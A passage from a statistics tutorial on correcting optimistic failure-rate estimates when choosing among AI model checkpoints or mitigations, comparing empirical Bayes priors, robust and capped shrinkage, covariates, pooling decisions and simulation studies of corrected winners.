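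Nonparametric maximum likelihood avoids these absurd results. It finds the prior, of any shape, that makes the counts most probable. This prior is always a finite set of failure rates, each with its own probability. Because it is a proper prior, the estimates rise with the count.

Jana and colleagues found this method and two closely related methods much more stable than Robbins's formula in simulations with 50 to 500 units whose true means were spread evenly between 0 and 3. They also predicted the goals of 745 ice hockey players from their goals the season before. The typical error (root mean squared) was about 6.0 goals for all three methods and 8.6 for a rule built on the worst possible prior. Learning the prior from the players therefore worked better than assuming the worst one, but a gamma prior learned from the same players might have done just as well.

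Eight candidates are far too few for such a flexible method. In the running example, the best-fitting prior allows only three failure rates: exactly zero, about 0.4% and about 0.8%. The resulting estimate for A, 0.24%, looks reasonable, but the prior also implies a nearly even chance that A can never fail. No developer should conclude that from 500 clean trials.

| How the prior is set | Estimate for A | Estimate for H |
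|---|---|---|
| One common rate for all candidates | 0.60% | 0.60% |
| Gamma prior, marginal maximum likelihood | 0.37% | 0.90% |
| Gamma prior, moments | 0.35% | 0.93% |
| Full hierarchical model, uniform prior on 1/b | 0.26% | 1.06% |
| Nonparametric maximum likelihood | 0.24% | about 0.8% |
| Robbins's formula | 0.20% | 0% |

All of these methods use the same eight counts, but their estimates for A differ from one another by about as much as any one of them differs from the observed 0%. A developer who reports a single figure should therefore say which method produced it, and ideally report how much the figure changes under a stronger and a weaker prior.

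### What large-sample theory promises

Much of the theory compares these methods with an ideal statistician who knows the true prior. In this literature, "regret" means how much larger a method's estimation error is than the ideal statistician's. It does not measure whether the method picks the wrong candidate.

Polyanskiy and Wu (2021), in *Sharp regret bounds for empirical Bayes and compound decision problems*, measure regret as the extra squared error summed over all k units, which here are candidates. If the Poisson means have a fixed upper limit, the smallest regret that any method can guarantee grows like (log k / log log k)². If the prior instead has a tail that decays at least exponentially, it grows like (log k)³. Both rates are much slower than k, so the regret per candidate approaches zero as k grows. Robbins's formula achieves both rates, which is surprising given its behaviour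 on eight counts.

These results describe large groups and leave out constant factors. Per unit, the second bound is proportional to (log k)³/k, which rises until k is about 20 and then falls, so it gives a developer with five to twenty candidates no reason to expect a small error.

Robbins's formula also loses its advantage in theory when a few units have very high means. Shen and Wu (2022), in *Empirical Bayes estimation*, assume only that the average of the means raised to some power p is bounded. For p = 2, the total excess error of nonparametric maximum likelihood, with some safeguards, grows like k to the power 3/5, apart from logarithmic factors, compared with k to the power 3/4 for a modified version of Robbins's formula. The original formula doesn't approach the ideal unless p is greater than 2.

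Assuming a particular shape for the prior leaves less to estimate from the data, but the assumed shape may be wrong. Polyanskiy and Wu point out that for several such families of priors, including normal priors, Efron had found an excess error proportional to 1/k for a unit with a given observation.

Binomial counts have no guarantee like the one James and Stein proved for normal measurements. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 1971 result by Johnson that no shrinkage method beats the observed rates for every set of true rates. Shrinkage with a beta-binomial model therefore helps only if the true failure rates are reasonably close together.

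### Good estimates and good choices

A poor prior distorts the reported failure rate more than it affects the choice of candidate. When every candidate has the same number of trials, the fitted prior cannot affect the choice, because any prior shared by all candidates gives the same ranking.

When candidates have unequal numbers of trials, the prior strength can change their ranking, but often doesn't. In the earlier comparison of no failures in 50 trials with one in 1,000, the second candidate has the lower posterior mean for every finite prior strength above about 11, if the group's rate stays at 0.6%. A developer who is very unsure of the prior can therefore still be sure which of the two to deploy, even though the second candidate's estimate rises from 0.15% at a strength of 110 to 0.31% at 700, and approaches 0.6% as the strength grows.

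Coey and Hung (2023), in *Empirical Bayes Selection for Value Maximization*, prove a general version of this for choosing the best units from a large group. They define the loss as how far the average value of the selected units falls short of what could be obtained by knowing the true prior. If the prior belongs to a known family with a few parameters, the loss is of order 1/k, although the error in the fitted parameters is typically of order 1/√k. More generally, the loss is of the same order as the square of the error in the prior.

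The squaring comes from multiplying two small quantities, the number of mistakes and the loss from each one. An inaccurate prior causes mistakes only for units close to the cutoff, and there are few of those. Each mistake also loses little, because a unit just below the cutoff is nearly as good as one just above it. Coey and Hung checked the rate by selecting the top 10% in simulated data, using a prior they had fitted to 4,677 internet experiments.

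The theorem assumes normal errors, noise levels unrelated to the true values, and a fixed share of units selected as the group grows. A developer who picks one checkpoint out of eight meets none of these conditions exactly. The reasoning about mistakes that do little harm still applies, but the 1/k rate does not carry over.

The assumption most likely to cause trouble is that a candidate's noise level is unrelated to its true failure rate. Developers tend to give more trials to candidates that they already consider promising or that worry them. The number of trials is then evidence about the failure rate, and using one prior for all candidates is wrong. Shrinkage would pull the estimate for a new mitigation with 50 trials toward an average set largely by older, better-tested ones, even if new mitigations tend to be worse, and this error can change which candidate the developer chooses.

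Chen, Lei and colleagues (2025) argue in *Compound Selection Decisions* that shrinkage and selection have different aims. Estimation methods usually try to minimise squared error over all units. A large error in H's estimate adds a lot to the squared error, but it does no harm to the choice as long as H still looks worse than A. Adding 0.2 percentage points to every estimate would also make the estimates worse without changing the ranking. The two aims coincide if the prior is right, but if it is wrong, a method that estimates well on average may still select badly.

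Their alternative is to optimise the decision directly. They consider rules that accept every unit whose measurement exceeds some threshold, estimate each rule's value from the data, and use the one with the highest estimate. As the group grows, this does at least as well as the best rule in the set. For the developer, the nearest equivalent is deciding which of many candidates to approve, given a maximum acceptable failure rate. The method needs a large group, since with eight candidates the estimated value of a rule would be as noisy as the counts. It also doesn't supply a failure rate, so it can't replace the posterior mean in the report.

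### Why plug-in intervals are too narrow

Statisticians call A's 95% interval of 0.10% to 0.76% a plug-in interval, because its calculation uses the estimates of a and b as if they were the true values. The interval accounts for chance in A's 500 trials but not for uncertainty about the prior, which is large when the group is small.

Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller (2020), in *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals*, describe a correction that Morris proposed in 1983 for normal measurements. If the sampling variance is σ², the weight is w, and the measurement lies a distance d from the centre toward which it shrinks, the plug-in variance is wσ². Morris adds

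2d²(1 − w)² / (k − 2)

As a rough guide, applying the correction to A, with σ² = 3, w = 0.42 and d = 3 failures, raises the variance from 1.25 to 2.27 and makes the interval about 35% wider. E has exactly the average number of failures, so its d is zero and its interval stays the same. Uncertainty about how far to shrink affects only candidates whose counts differ from the average, and a developer who selects the lowest count will usually have picked one of those.

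A full hierarchical model makes a similar allowance automatically. In the calculation that gave A an estimate of 0.26%, uncertainty about the weight accounts for about two-fifths of the posterior variance. Tak and colleagues obtain an interval by fitting a gamma distribution to the posterior mean and variance. For A, their method gives an interval of 0.02% to 0.77%. This is wider than the plug-in interval, and nearly all the extra width is at the lower end because this model also shrinks A less.

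Laird and Louis (1987) use a bootstrap, which measures uncertainty by simulation. They draw many artificial groups of eight candidates from the fitted prior, generate failure counts for them, and fit a new prior to each group. Averaging A's posterior distribution over all the refitted priors gives a wider interval, because the priors differ between groups. But the simulation starts from the original fit. If that fit pooled completely, all the simulated candidates have the same underlying failure rate, and the bootstrap will understate how much the real candidates might differ.

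As a related check, software by Tak and colleagues simulates groups from a fitted model and counts how often the intervals contain the true rates. A developer can run it with eight candidates and 500 trials each, which is more informative than a theorem about large groups. However, the check assumes that the shape of the prior is correct.

Armstrong and colleagues show that a nominal 95% plug-in interval built on a normal prior may contain the true value as little as 74% of the time if the true values follow a distribution with a different shape but the same variance. This worst case requires very heavy shrinkage. At a weight of 0.42, their formula gives a minimum of about 92%, so the prior's shape is a smaller worry in the running example than its strength.

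Their remedy keeps the interval centred on the same estimate and widens it enough to cover the worst distribution with the given variance. Another version also uses the fourth moment, a measure of how heavy the tails are. If the true values are normal and the weight is at least 0.1, its interval is at most 11.4% longer than the plug-in interval.

The guarantee holds only as the number of units grows, because the method needs accurate estimates of the variance and the fourth moment, which eight counts can't provide. It also covers units only on average. If the true rates are fixed, the intervals for typical candidates may contain the truth more than 95% of the time and those for extreme candidates less often. A developer who looks only at the interval for the candidate with the fewest failures therefore can't assume it has 95% coverage.

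### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers who assess safety-critical software, such as a nuclear power plant's protection system, face a similar shortage of evidence. They often have one system, thousands of successful tests and no failures, so they have no group from which to estimate a prior. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, develop an approach in which the assessor specifies only part of a prior.

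In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states a few probabilities that the evidence supports, for example a 90% probability that the failure rate is below some limit. The evidence might be the quality of the development process or how the same software has performed elsewhere. Many priors are consistent with these probabilities, so the method applies Bayes' rule to all of them and uses the least favourable result.

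In the running example, the gamma prior gives A a 23% chance of completing another 500 trials without a failure. Suppose an assessor will say only that this prior puts a 56% probability on a failure rate of at most 0.6%. Salako and Muhammad's formula then gives a worst case of 4% for that chance. The prior that produces this worst case puts the 56% at exactly 0.6% and the other 44% at about 0.77%. If the 44% were at a much higher rate, the 500 clean trials would have all but ruled that rate out, and it would barely affect the result.

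If the assessor also states a 14% probability that the failure rate is at most 0.3%, the worst case rises to 12%. As the assessor adds more such statements, the worst case approaches the 23% given by the full gamma prior. The difference between 4% and the optimistic 23% therefore comes from the detailed shape of the prior, which nobody had real evidence for.

If the true prior agrees with the assessor's statements, the worst-case probability from this approach never exceeds the correct posterior probability, whatever the count. It therefore remains a safe lower limit when a developer picks the candidate with the fewest failures, an advantage that users of the approach don't usually need. The statements must come from outside the test, because deriving the 56% from the same eight counts would bring back the small-group problem.

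The result is also a cautious upper limit on the failure rate, so the selected candidate would usually fail less often than reported. Empirical Bayes instead aims for an expected rate, with errors that average zero after selection. The limit is better for claiming that a system is safe enough to deploy, and the expected rate is better for comparing costs.

Salako and Muhammad stress that a prior is conservative only relative to a particular claim. The worst prior for predicting failure-free operation differs from the worst prior for setting an upper limit on the failure rate, so an assessor can't use one pessimistic prior for everything. A conservative prior also doesn't automatically make the model of the trials conservative. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) applies conservative Bayesian inference to tests whose outcomes may depend on one another,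 and Salako and Muhammad report from related work that even small departures from independence can change the conclusions substantially.

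## When one candidate really is different

The gamma priors fitted so far suit candidates that differ modestly. Sometimes one candidate differs much more from the rest, because a new safeguard removes nearly all failures or a training run went wrong. A single gamma prior handles both cases badly.

The posterior mean, (a + y)/(b + n), is linear in the failure count y, so when all candidates have the same number of trials, each estimate moves the same fraction of the way from its observed rate to the group's rate. In the running example that fraction is 58%, whether a count is one failure from the average or forty. The same is true with a beta prior.

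Robbins's formula, (y + 1) × P(y + 1)/P(y), shows where the straight line comes from. Under a gamma prior,

P(y + 1)/P(y) = (a + y)/(y + 1) × n/(b + n)

The factor y + 1 cancels, leaving (a + y) × n/(b + n), which is linear in y. With most other priors, the terms don't cancel this way and the estimate follows a curve. That curve can shrink counts near the average heavily and counts far from it only lightly, which is called adaptive shrinkage.

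Pericchi and Pérez (2026), in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, study the "Clemente problem", a name they take from Efron. The baseball player Roberto Clemente got hits in 40.0% of his first 45 at-bats in 1970. Shrinking that rate toward the 18-player average of 26.5% gave a prediction of 29.0% for the rest of the season, but he hit 34.6%.

### A clean candidate among poor ones

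Suppose eight candidates fail 0, 9, 10, 10, 11, 12, 13 and 15 times in 500 trials each. The mean is 10 and the variance is 20, so the moment fit gives a = 100/(20 − 10) = 10 and b = 500. The weight on each candidate's own data is 0.5, so the candidate with no failures gets an estimate of 1.0%, halfway between zero and the group mean of 2%.

That estimate is hard to believe. A candidate with a true rate of 1.0% would have no failures in 500 trials only 0.7% of the time. The estimate is also above the 3/n upper limit of 0.6%, which uses only the candidate's own trials. Selection makes that limit too low, but luck is a very unlikely explanation for this result. If all eight candidates had the same rate, the chance that at least one would have none of the 80 failures is about 1 in 5,400.

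The estimate stays too high because the prior puts almost no probability near zero. With a = 10, the density at low rates is roughly proportional to p⁹, and the prior gives a candidate about one chance in nine million of having a rate below 0.2%. Five hundred trials without a failure are too few to bring the estimate below the limit. Marginal maximum likelihood fits a wider prior, with a ≈ 5, but the candidate's estimated rate is then 0.66%, which is still above the limit.

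The developer would pick the clean candidate under any of these estimates, because each candidate had the same number of trials. The harm comes later if a maximum failure rate of, say, 0.5% leads the developer to reject a safeguard that works. Pericchi and Pérez mention a similar complaint about hospital ratings, where a couple of poor performers pulled down the ratings of hospitals with perfect scores.

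### A bad candidate among ordinary ones

If H had 40 failures instead of 7 in the running example and the other seven counts stayed the same, the mean would rise to 7.1 and the variance to 179. In the moment fit, a would fall from 4.2 to 0.30 and b from 700 to about 21, which would raise the weight on each candidate's own data from 0.42 to 0.96. A's estimate would fall from 0.35% to 0.057%.

H's count has nearly removed the correction for A, the candidate that the developer will deploy, even though nothing about A has changed and nobody would deploy H. A less extreme count also weakens the correction a lot. With 10 failures for H, A's estimate is 0.23%, and with 20 it is 0.10%.

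To cover both H's 8% and the others' 0% to 1%, a gamma prior must be very wide. With its shape parameter a below 1, its density is highest at zero, so under this prior very safe candidates are common and a count of zero is good evidence that a candidate is one of them. Marginal maximum likelihood is less sensitive to the single large count, but its estimate for A is still only 0.11%.

If the developer leaves H out and fits the prior to the other seven counts, a is about 11.3, b is about 2,300, and A's estimate is 0.40%. Leaving H out therefore changes A's estimate by a factor of seven, far more than the choice between the method of moments and maximum likelihood does.

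### What a predictive check catches

A predictive check measures how often the fitted model would produce counts like the observed ones. Under the fitted model, the probability of a zero count for the clean candidate is (500/1,000)¹⁰, or 0.1%. Even with eight candidates, only 0.8% of comparisons would include a zero. A developer who sees this should look further before reporting the 1.0% estimate.

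The same check does not flag H. Under the prior with a = 0.30, a candidate has 40 or more failures 3.5% of the time, so about a quarter of groups of eight would contain one. Including H in the fit widens the prior so much that H's own count looks ordinary. The other counts don't reveal the problem either. The model predicts about three zeros among the eight, and there is only one, but one or fewer would occur 12% of the time.

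A better check fits the prior to seven candidates and uses it to predict the eighth. For H, the prior fitted to the other seven predicts about 2.4 failures with a standard deviation of 1.7, which makes a count of 40 practically impossible. For the clean candidate, the other seven counts vary less than expected from chance alone, so the fit gives them all the same failure rate, 2.3%. A candidate with that rate would finish the test without a failure about once in 90,000 times.

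The check has to account for the number of candidates, because the developer will naturally examine the most extreme one. In the original running example, given the other seven counts, A had a 4.7% chance of showing zero failures, which looks suspicious on its own. But with eight candidates, at least one would show zero failures about a third of the time.

The same leave-one-out fits work poorly as estimates in small groups, although they prevent a candidate's luck from affecting its own prior. The clean candidate would get 2.3%, as if nobody had tested it, because the other seven show no sign that candidates differ. A's estimate in the running example would rise to 0.55%. When H has 40 failures, leaving out A doesn't help because H is still among the other seven, and A gets 0.067%.

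### Limits on how far an estimate may move

An older remedy, described in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975), applies the usual shrinkage but never moves the estimate more than a fixed number of standard deviations from the measurement.

Capping how far shrinkage can move an estimate protects individual units, whose error can grow even as the total error falls. For normal measurements, Efron and Morris put the worst expected squared error for one of k units at about k/4 times that of its raw measurement, so about twice as large for eight candidates. For the 18 baseball players, the ratio is 4.60. A cap of 0.68 standard deviations lowers it to 1.52 and keeps 80% of the reduction in total error.

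On the actual batting data, the cap raised Clemente's prediction from 29.0% to 35.1%, close to the 34.6% he went on to hit. It also raised the predictions for the players with the next three highest early averages, making all three less accurate. The worst prediction was for Munson, who started at 17.8% and then hit 31.6%. The cap lowered his estimate from 24.4% to 21.8%. Overall, ordinary shrinkage reduced squared error by a factor of 3.5 compared with the raw averages, the capped version by 3.0, and a looser cap by 3.9. But Efron and Morris had deliberately included an unusually good hitter, so these data can't show how often such exceptions occur.

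The same cap can serve as a rough guide for failure counts. In the example with the clean candidate, the standard deviation of a typical count due to chance is √10, or about 3.2 failures, so the estimate may rise by at most about 2.1 failures, to 0.43%. In the running example the cap is about 1.2 failures, which lowers A's estimate from 0.35% to 0.24%. The cap applies whether a candidate is a real exception or just lucky. Because the developer always picks the candidate with the lowest count, the cap will often undo part of the correction that shrinkage was meant to make to that candidate's estimate.

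Koenker and Gu (2026), in *A Note on Robustifying Empirical Bayes*, trace this kind of cap to a 1952 proposal by Hodges and Lehmann. Among all rules whose expected squared error stays below a set ceiling for every possible true value, theirs has the lowest average error under the prior. Hodges and Lehmann showed that this is the same as replacing the prior G₀ with a mixture

(1 − ε) G₀ + ε H

where ε is the share of exceptions and H is the least favourable distribution those exceptions could have. If G₀ is normal, a simplified version of the problem leads to Efron and Morris's rule, which shrinks linearly in the middle and shifts measurements in the tails by a constant.

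Koenker and Gu give an example in which the prior allows only two true values, −2 and 2. With ε = 0.2, the worst expected squared error is about 1.67 times that of the raw measurement, while the original Bayes rule's error has no upper limit. Their measurements can lie arbitrarily far out on either side, but failure counts cannot go below zero. In the running example, zero is only 1.7 standard deviations below the mean, so an exceptionally good candidate has little room to stand out.

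### Priors that expect exceptions

A developer can choose a prior that makes exceptions less surprising instead of capping the estimate. For the baseball data, Pericchi and Pérez replace the normal prior with two alternatives that have heavier tails. The double-exponential prior behaves much like Efron and Morris's cap. The Cauchy prior has even heavier tails, and its pull toward the group average weakens as a measurement moves further away, until it almost vanishes.

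With the Cauchy prior, the prediction for Clemente rises from 29.0% to 31.4%, and the mean squared error over all 18 players falls by 5%. Fully Bayesian versions with heavy-tailed priors reduce this error by up to 7%. The prediction for Munson again gets worse. These are small gains on one data set with a known outlier, so they are weak evidence that heavy tails help in general.

Pericchi and Pérez also tried two standard scores for comparing models, WAIC and leave-one-out cross-validation. Both slightly favoured the normal prior, which had predicted less accurately, but the differences were well within the scores' standard errors. If 18 players are too few for these scores to identify the better prior, eight candidates are too few as well.

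Hamura, Irie and Sugasawa (2019), in *On Global-local Shrinkage Priors for Count Data*, carry the idea over to Poisson counts. They give each unit its own scale factor u, which changes the prior strength from b to b/u. The posterior mean for a known u is

(a + y)/(b/u + n)

Since u is unknown, the model averages over its possible values. A very high count makes a large u likely, and the prior then has almost no weight. If the distribution of u has a heavy enough tail, the difference between the estimate and the observed count approaches zero as the count grows.

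The simulations had 200 units, of which 5% or 10% came from a group with much higher rates. In one setting with 5% outliers, the ordinary gamma model had a mean squared error of 3.86 for the outliers, compared with 2.86 for the heaviest-tailed prior. The gamma model's 95% intervals contained the outliers' true rates only 81% of the time, compared with 92% for the heaviest-tailed prior. For the other units, the heaviest-tailed prior was slightly worse, with an error of 0.28 instead of 0.25. In another setting, where the ordinary units were more alike, the gamma model's intervals contained the outliers' true rates only 70% of the time.

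These priors would keep a developer from underestimating H. But the theorem applies only to very high counts, and the clean candidate has a count of zero. It would also be much harder to estimate the distribution of u from eight candidates than from 200.

A mixture prior is easier to adapt to both cases. Suppose that 90% of candidates come from the gamma prior fitted to the seven candidates other than H, and 10% come from a broad exponential distribution with a mean of 8%. With 40 failures, H almost certainly belongs to the broad group, so its estimate is 8.0%. A's estimate is 0.40%, almost the same as if the developer had left H out. The exact shape of the broad distribution hardly matters, because 40 failures are enough to estimate H's rate from its own trials.

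A clean record contains much less information. Suppose that 10% of candidates are in a safe group with a failure rate of 0.1%, or 0.5 expected failures per 500 trials, and that the rest follow the fitted gamma prior with a = 10. The probability of zero failures is 61% in the safe group and 0.1% among the rest, so a candidate with no failures has about a 99% chance of being in the safe group. Its estimated failure rate falls from 1.0% under the gamma prior alone to 0.11%.

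That figure depends almost entirely on the assumed 0.1% rate for the safe group. The estimate would be 0.44% if that rate were 0.4%, and 0.03% if it were 0.02%. Five hundred clean trials are strong evidence that this candidate is unlike the others, but we can't tell from them whether its rate is 0.4% or 0.02%.

The mixture also has a drawback when no candidate is exceptional. Adding the same 10% safe group to the running example's prior lowers A's estimate from 0.35% to 0.25%. If no such group exists, a candidate with no failures will on average have a true failure rate 0.10 percentage points higher than reported. The developer has then brought back part of the optimizer's curse by giving a lucky candidate too much credit.

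### Using what was known before the test

A developer often has reason to expect one candidate to do better than the others. The prior can include this information through a covariate, which is a recorded feature such as the training step or the type of mitigation. Each candidate then has its own prior mean, predicted from its features, instead of the single group rate.

Ignatiadis and Wager (2019) use film ratings to explain the method in *Covariate-Powered Empirical Bayes Estimation*. A film with few reviews has an unreliable average, but its genre, length and cast help to predict what a larger audience would think. Their estimate is the same kind of weighted average as before, with this prediction in place of the group's rate. If the predictions leave large differences between films unexplained, the estimate gives more weight to each film's own reviews. The linear version of this model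 goes back to Fay and Herriot (1979), who needed estimates for small groups of people in census data.

Suppose the eight candidates in the running example are successive checkpoints with failure counts, in training order, of 7, 5, 4, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 0, where A is the last. A Poisson regression in which the log of the rate is linear in the training step predicts a rate of 0.14% for A. The counts vary less around this curve than expected by chance, so A's estimate shrinks all the way to the curve. Using training step as a covariate therefore lowers A's estimate from 0.35% to 0.14%. The prediction is imprecise, with a rough 95% interval from 0.05% to 0.43%.

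Covariates can also change the ranking when all candidates had the same number of trials. C and D each had two failures, but D gets the lower estimate if it is a later checkpoint in a run where failures are declining.

With only eight candidates, the developer should choose the covariate before looking at the counts. Someone who tries the training step, the learning rate and the size of the safety dataset will probably find that one of them correlates with the failures by chance. The regression doesn't correct for this additional form of selection.

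To guard against overfitting, Ignatiadis and Wager split the units in two, then learn the prediction from one half and estimate the remaining spread from the other. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, the resulting estimates improve on both the raw measurements and the predictions alone, even if the assumed model is wrong. The method is better suited to thousands of films than to two groups of four checkpoints.

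A category with only one member doesn't help estimate that member's failure rate. If A is the only candidate with an output filter, a regression with a separate term for filters fits A's count exactly and predicts a rate of 0%, which implicitly removes A from the pool.

### Which candidates belong in one pool

If the clean candidate is the only one of the eight with an output filter, the eight candidates were not exchangeable and should not have been pooled to produce the 1.0% estimate.

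The fifth of eight successive checkpoints should resemble the fourth and sixth more than the first, so a model that treats all eight as interchangeable discards useful information. Near-copies also make the group seem larger than it effectively is. For example, eight checkpoints from only two training runs provide little evidence about how much training runs differ.

Medical researchers face a similar decision in basket trials, which test one drug on several groups of patients ("baskets") who have different diseases but usually share a genetic change. *A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials* (Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues, 2023) uses a trial of the cancer drug vemurafenib as its example. The plan called for 13 patients per basket, but the thyroid cancer basket had only seven. The trial had about as many baskets as a developer has candidates, but its outcomes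 were far more common than a developer's. It treated a 15% response rate as a sign that the drug was inactive and aimed for 45%.

One of the reviewed methods measures how much the baskets differ and adjusts the amount of pooling to match. The standard form of this method stops pooling for all the baskets when a single one is unusual. H caused the same problem with its 40 failures.

Another method, EXNEX, gives each basket a prior probability of belonging to the common pool and otherwise analyses it on its own. Users typically set this probability to 0.5. Daniells and colleagues argue that the data then don't shift this probability enough, so an unusual basket still has too much influence on the others. In drug trials, borrowing from baskets with a high response rate can make an inactive treatment look effective. In safety testing, borrowing from the records of safe candidates can similarly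 make a dangerous one look acceptable.

A gamma version of EXNEX shows the drawback of that flexibility. If the separate analysis uses an exponential prior with the group's mean and has a probability of 0.5, the clean candidate's estimate falls from 1.0% to 0.19%. But the estimate for A in the running example also falls, from 0.35% to 0.21%, although there is no sign in its record that A is unusual. Lowering the probability of a separate analysis to 0.1 would bring A's estimate back up to 0.31%.

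Daniells and colleagues propose analysing a basket separately if its observed rate differs from every other basket's by more than a chosen cut-off. For the remaining baskets, the probability of pooling depends on how similar their results are. In their simulations with one unusual basket, this method kept false positives at the intended level and detected effective treatments more often than separate analyses did.

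A cut-off of one percentage point works well in the examples here. It removes H when H has 40 failures, since the nearest count, 5, is seven points away. It also removes the clean candidate and leaves the original running example unchanged. But it would keep two bad candidates with 40 and 41 failures, because each has a close neighbour. The developer also needs to fix the cut-off before testing. Daniells and colleagues suggest simulating the trial to choose it.

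The table compares the estimates for the candidate with no failures. It leaves out EXNEX, which depends heavily on the prior for the separate analysis.

| Method | Clean candidate, others fail 9 to 15 times | A, running example | A, when H fails 40 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma prior fitted to all eight by moments | 1.0% | 0.35% | 0.057% |
| Gamma prior fitted to the other seven | 2.3% | 0.55% | 0.067% |
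| Fit to all eight, movement capped at 0.68 standard deviations | 0.43% | 0.24% | 0.057% |
| Fit to all eight, mixed with 10% of candidates at 0.1% | 0.11% | 0.25% | 0.063% |
| Outliers removed at a gap of one point | its own trials only | 0.35% | 0.40% |

Which candidates to pool can also depend on the type of failure. *Robust Bayesian hierarchical models for basket trials* lets a group share information with the others on toxicity but not on efficacy, or the reverse. A model with a new output filter might likewise resemble the other candidates in how often it refuses harmless requests, but not in how often it leaks passwords.

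### When one error costs more than the other

Overstating a safe candidate's failure rate does a different kind of harm from understating a dangerous one's. If the clean candidate's true rate is 0.1% and the developer reports 1.0%, the likely result is a delay, a rejected safeguard or an unnecessary extra safeguard. If A's true rate is 0.40% and the developer reports 0.057%, someone planning for a million uses will expect 570 failures, but users will suffer 4,000 before anyone corrects the estimate.

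Squared error treats both mistakes alike. Pericchi and Pérez consider losses that multiply the squared error by a weight w(p), which depends on the true rate p. The best estimate is then

E[w(p) × p | data] / E[w(p) | data]

Their own weights protect exceptional units both above and below the average. A developer who worries mainly about dangerous candidates could set w(p) = p, so that an error counts twice as much when the true rate is twice as high. Under a gamma prior, the estimate becomes (a + y + 1)/(b + n), which is equivalent to adding one failure to the record. In the running example, this raises A's estimate from 0.35% to 0.43%.

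Another option is to make the penalty proportional to the size of the error, but steeper on one side. If understating the rate is penalized four times as heavily as overstating it by the same amount, the best figure to report is the 80th percentile of the posterior distribution, which is 0.48% for A. Both figures are deliberately cautious, so the developer should label them as such and report them alongside the posterior mean.

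This kind of caution only partly makes up for a bad prior. When H has 40 failures and all eight candidates are in the fit, the extra imaginary failure raises A's estimate from 0.057% to 0.25%, still well below the 0.40% obtained when H is left out.

Pooling can also understate a dangerous candidate's failure rate. After leaving H out of the fit, the developer might still apply the resulting prior to H. The estimate would then be (11.3 + 40)/(2,300 + 500), or about 1.8%, although H failed 8% of its trials. Efron and Morris's cap would prevent this by keeping the estimate above 7%, even with a standard deviation of 6.3 failures for H's count. A developer could apply the cap only to candidates with more failures than average, which would limit how far pooling can lower a high failure rate while still letting it correct a rate that is low by luck.

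When a candidate looks exceptionally good, testing it more is better than refining the prior. If the clean candidate's true failure rate is 1.0%, another 500 trials should produce about five failures, and the chance of a second clean run is only 0.7%. That chance rises to 61% if the true rate is 0.1%.

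## Simulation studies of corrected winners

A developer who deploys a candidate never learns its true failure rate, only how many failures turn up later. In a simulation, researchers choose the true rates, generate random test results from them, pick a winner and correct its estimate. After thousands of repetitions, they know the average surprise and regret almost exactly. But these averages depend on the rates they chose, and the simulation can't show whether real checkpoints or mitigations differ in the same way. A correction also does well almost automatically if it uses the same prior that generated the true rates, so simulations are more informative when the correction's assumptions are wrong.

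### Nine corrections on simulated experiments

Berman and colleagues compared nine corrections on simulated experiments with two treatments (arms) and 20 to 100 observations in total. Outcomes were normally distributed, and higher was better. The gap between the arms' true means ranged from zero to one standard deviation of a single outcome. They simulated each setting 20,000 times.

Four of the nine corrections are versions of the bootstrap. The basic version draws many new data sets from the observed one, measures how far each new winner's mean exceeds the same arm's original mean, and subtracts the average excess from the reported estimate. Sample splitting picks the winner on one half of the data and estimates its mean from the other half. Cross-fitting repeats this with the halves swapped and averages the two estimates. Conditional inference, in a version by Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey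 (2024), uses the distribution an arm's estimate would have across only those experiments in which that arm wins. Empirical likelihood gives an interval without assuming normal outcomes. The ninth correction is empirical Bayes shrinkage, which estimates the spread of true means by the method of moments.

No correction was best on every criterion. The table gives the recommendations that Berman and colleagues drew from their results.

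| True gap between the arms | Least bias for the selected arm | Lowest mean squared error | Most reliable 95% intervals | Lowest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Cross-fitting | Shrinkage | Sample splitting | Always zero |
| 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations | Cross-fitting | Shrinkage or no correction | Empirical likelihood or conditional inference | No correction |
| 0.8 standard deviations | No correction | No correction | No correction | No correction |
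| Simulated A/B testing platform | Cross-fitting | Shrinkage | Empirical likelihood | No correction |

Their conclusion contradicts one entry: for equal arms, it credits the bootstrap with the lowest mean squared error.

For two equal arms with known sampling error, we can calculate the errors of four of the methods from their formulas. We give these errors in units of the standard error of one arm's mean.

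| Method | Average error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | +0.56 | 1.00 |
| Shrinkage | +0.18 | 0.67 |
| Cross-fitting | 0 | 1.32 |
| Sample splitting | 0 | 2.00 |

With two arms, the fitted spread is zero whenever the observed difference is smaller than its standard error. When the arms have equal true failure rates, this happens in 68% of experiments, and shrinkage then pools the arms completely, as it should. In the other 32%, shrinkage treats part of a chance difference as real, so a third of the original bias remains overall. Cross-fitting has no bias here, but its estimates are noisier.

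The 1.32 for cross-fitting is 1 + 1/π. A lucky run of outcomes for an arm in one half of the data makes that half more likely to pick the arm, and also raises the arm's estimate if the other half picked it, so the two halves' estimates are correlated. The usual interval formula ignores this correlation, so cross-fitting's intervals can be too narrow in small samples when arms are tied.

When the gap is 0.8 standard deviations and each arm has 50 observations, the better arm almost always wins, so there is hardly any bias to remove. Shrinkage then makes the winner's estimate too low by about 0.025 standard deviations, which is less than a fifth of its standard error.

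A bootstrap correction changes the winner's estimate but not which option is chosen, so it leaves regret unchanged. Splitting the data increases regret because the choice uses less data. With 100 observations and a gap of 0.2 standard deviations, the formula in Berman and colleagues' paper gives an average regret of 0.032 standard deviations when the choice uses all the data and 0.048 when it uses half. At a gap of 0.5, regret rises from 0.003 to 0.019.

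They also simulated experiments with up to ten arms, calibrated to data from Optimizely, a commercial A/B testing platform. Each experiment had 5,700 visitors in total, with a base conversion rate of 63.3%. About 82% of arms had no effect, and the effects of the others had a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. With few arms, cross-fitting had the least bias and shrinkage the lowest squared error. As the number of arms grew, shrinkage and the bootstrap became more competitive on bias, and the bootstrap overtook shrinkage on squared error.

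The simulation posed an easier problem than choosing among the eight candidates in the running example. On these figures, the ideal weight on an arm's own data is about 0.94 with two arms and 0.75 with ten, compared with 0.42 in the running example. The simulation therefore tested fairly mild shrinkage.

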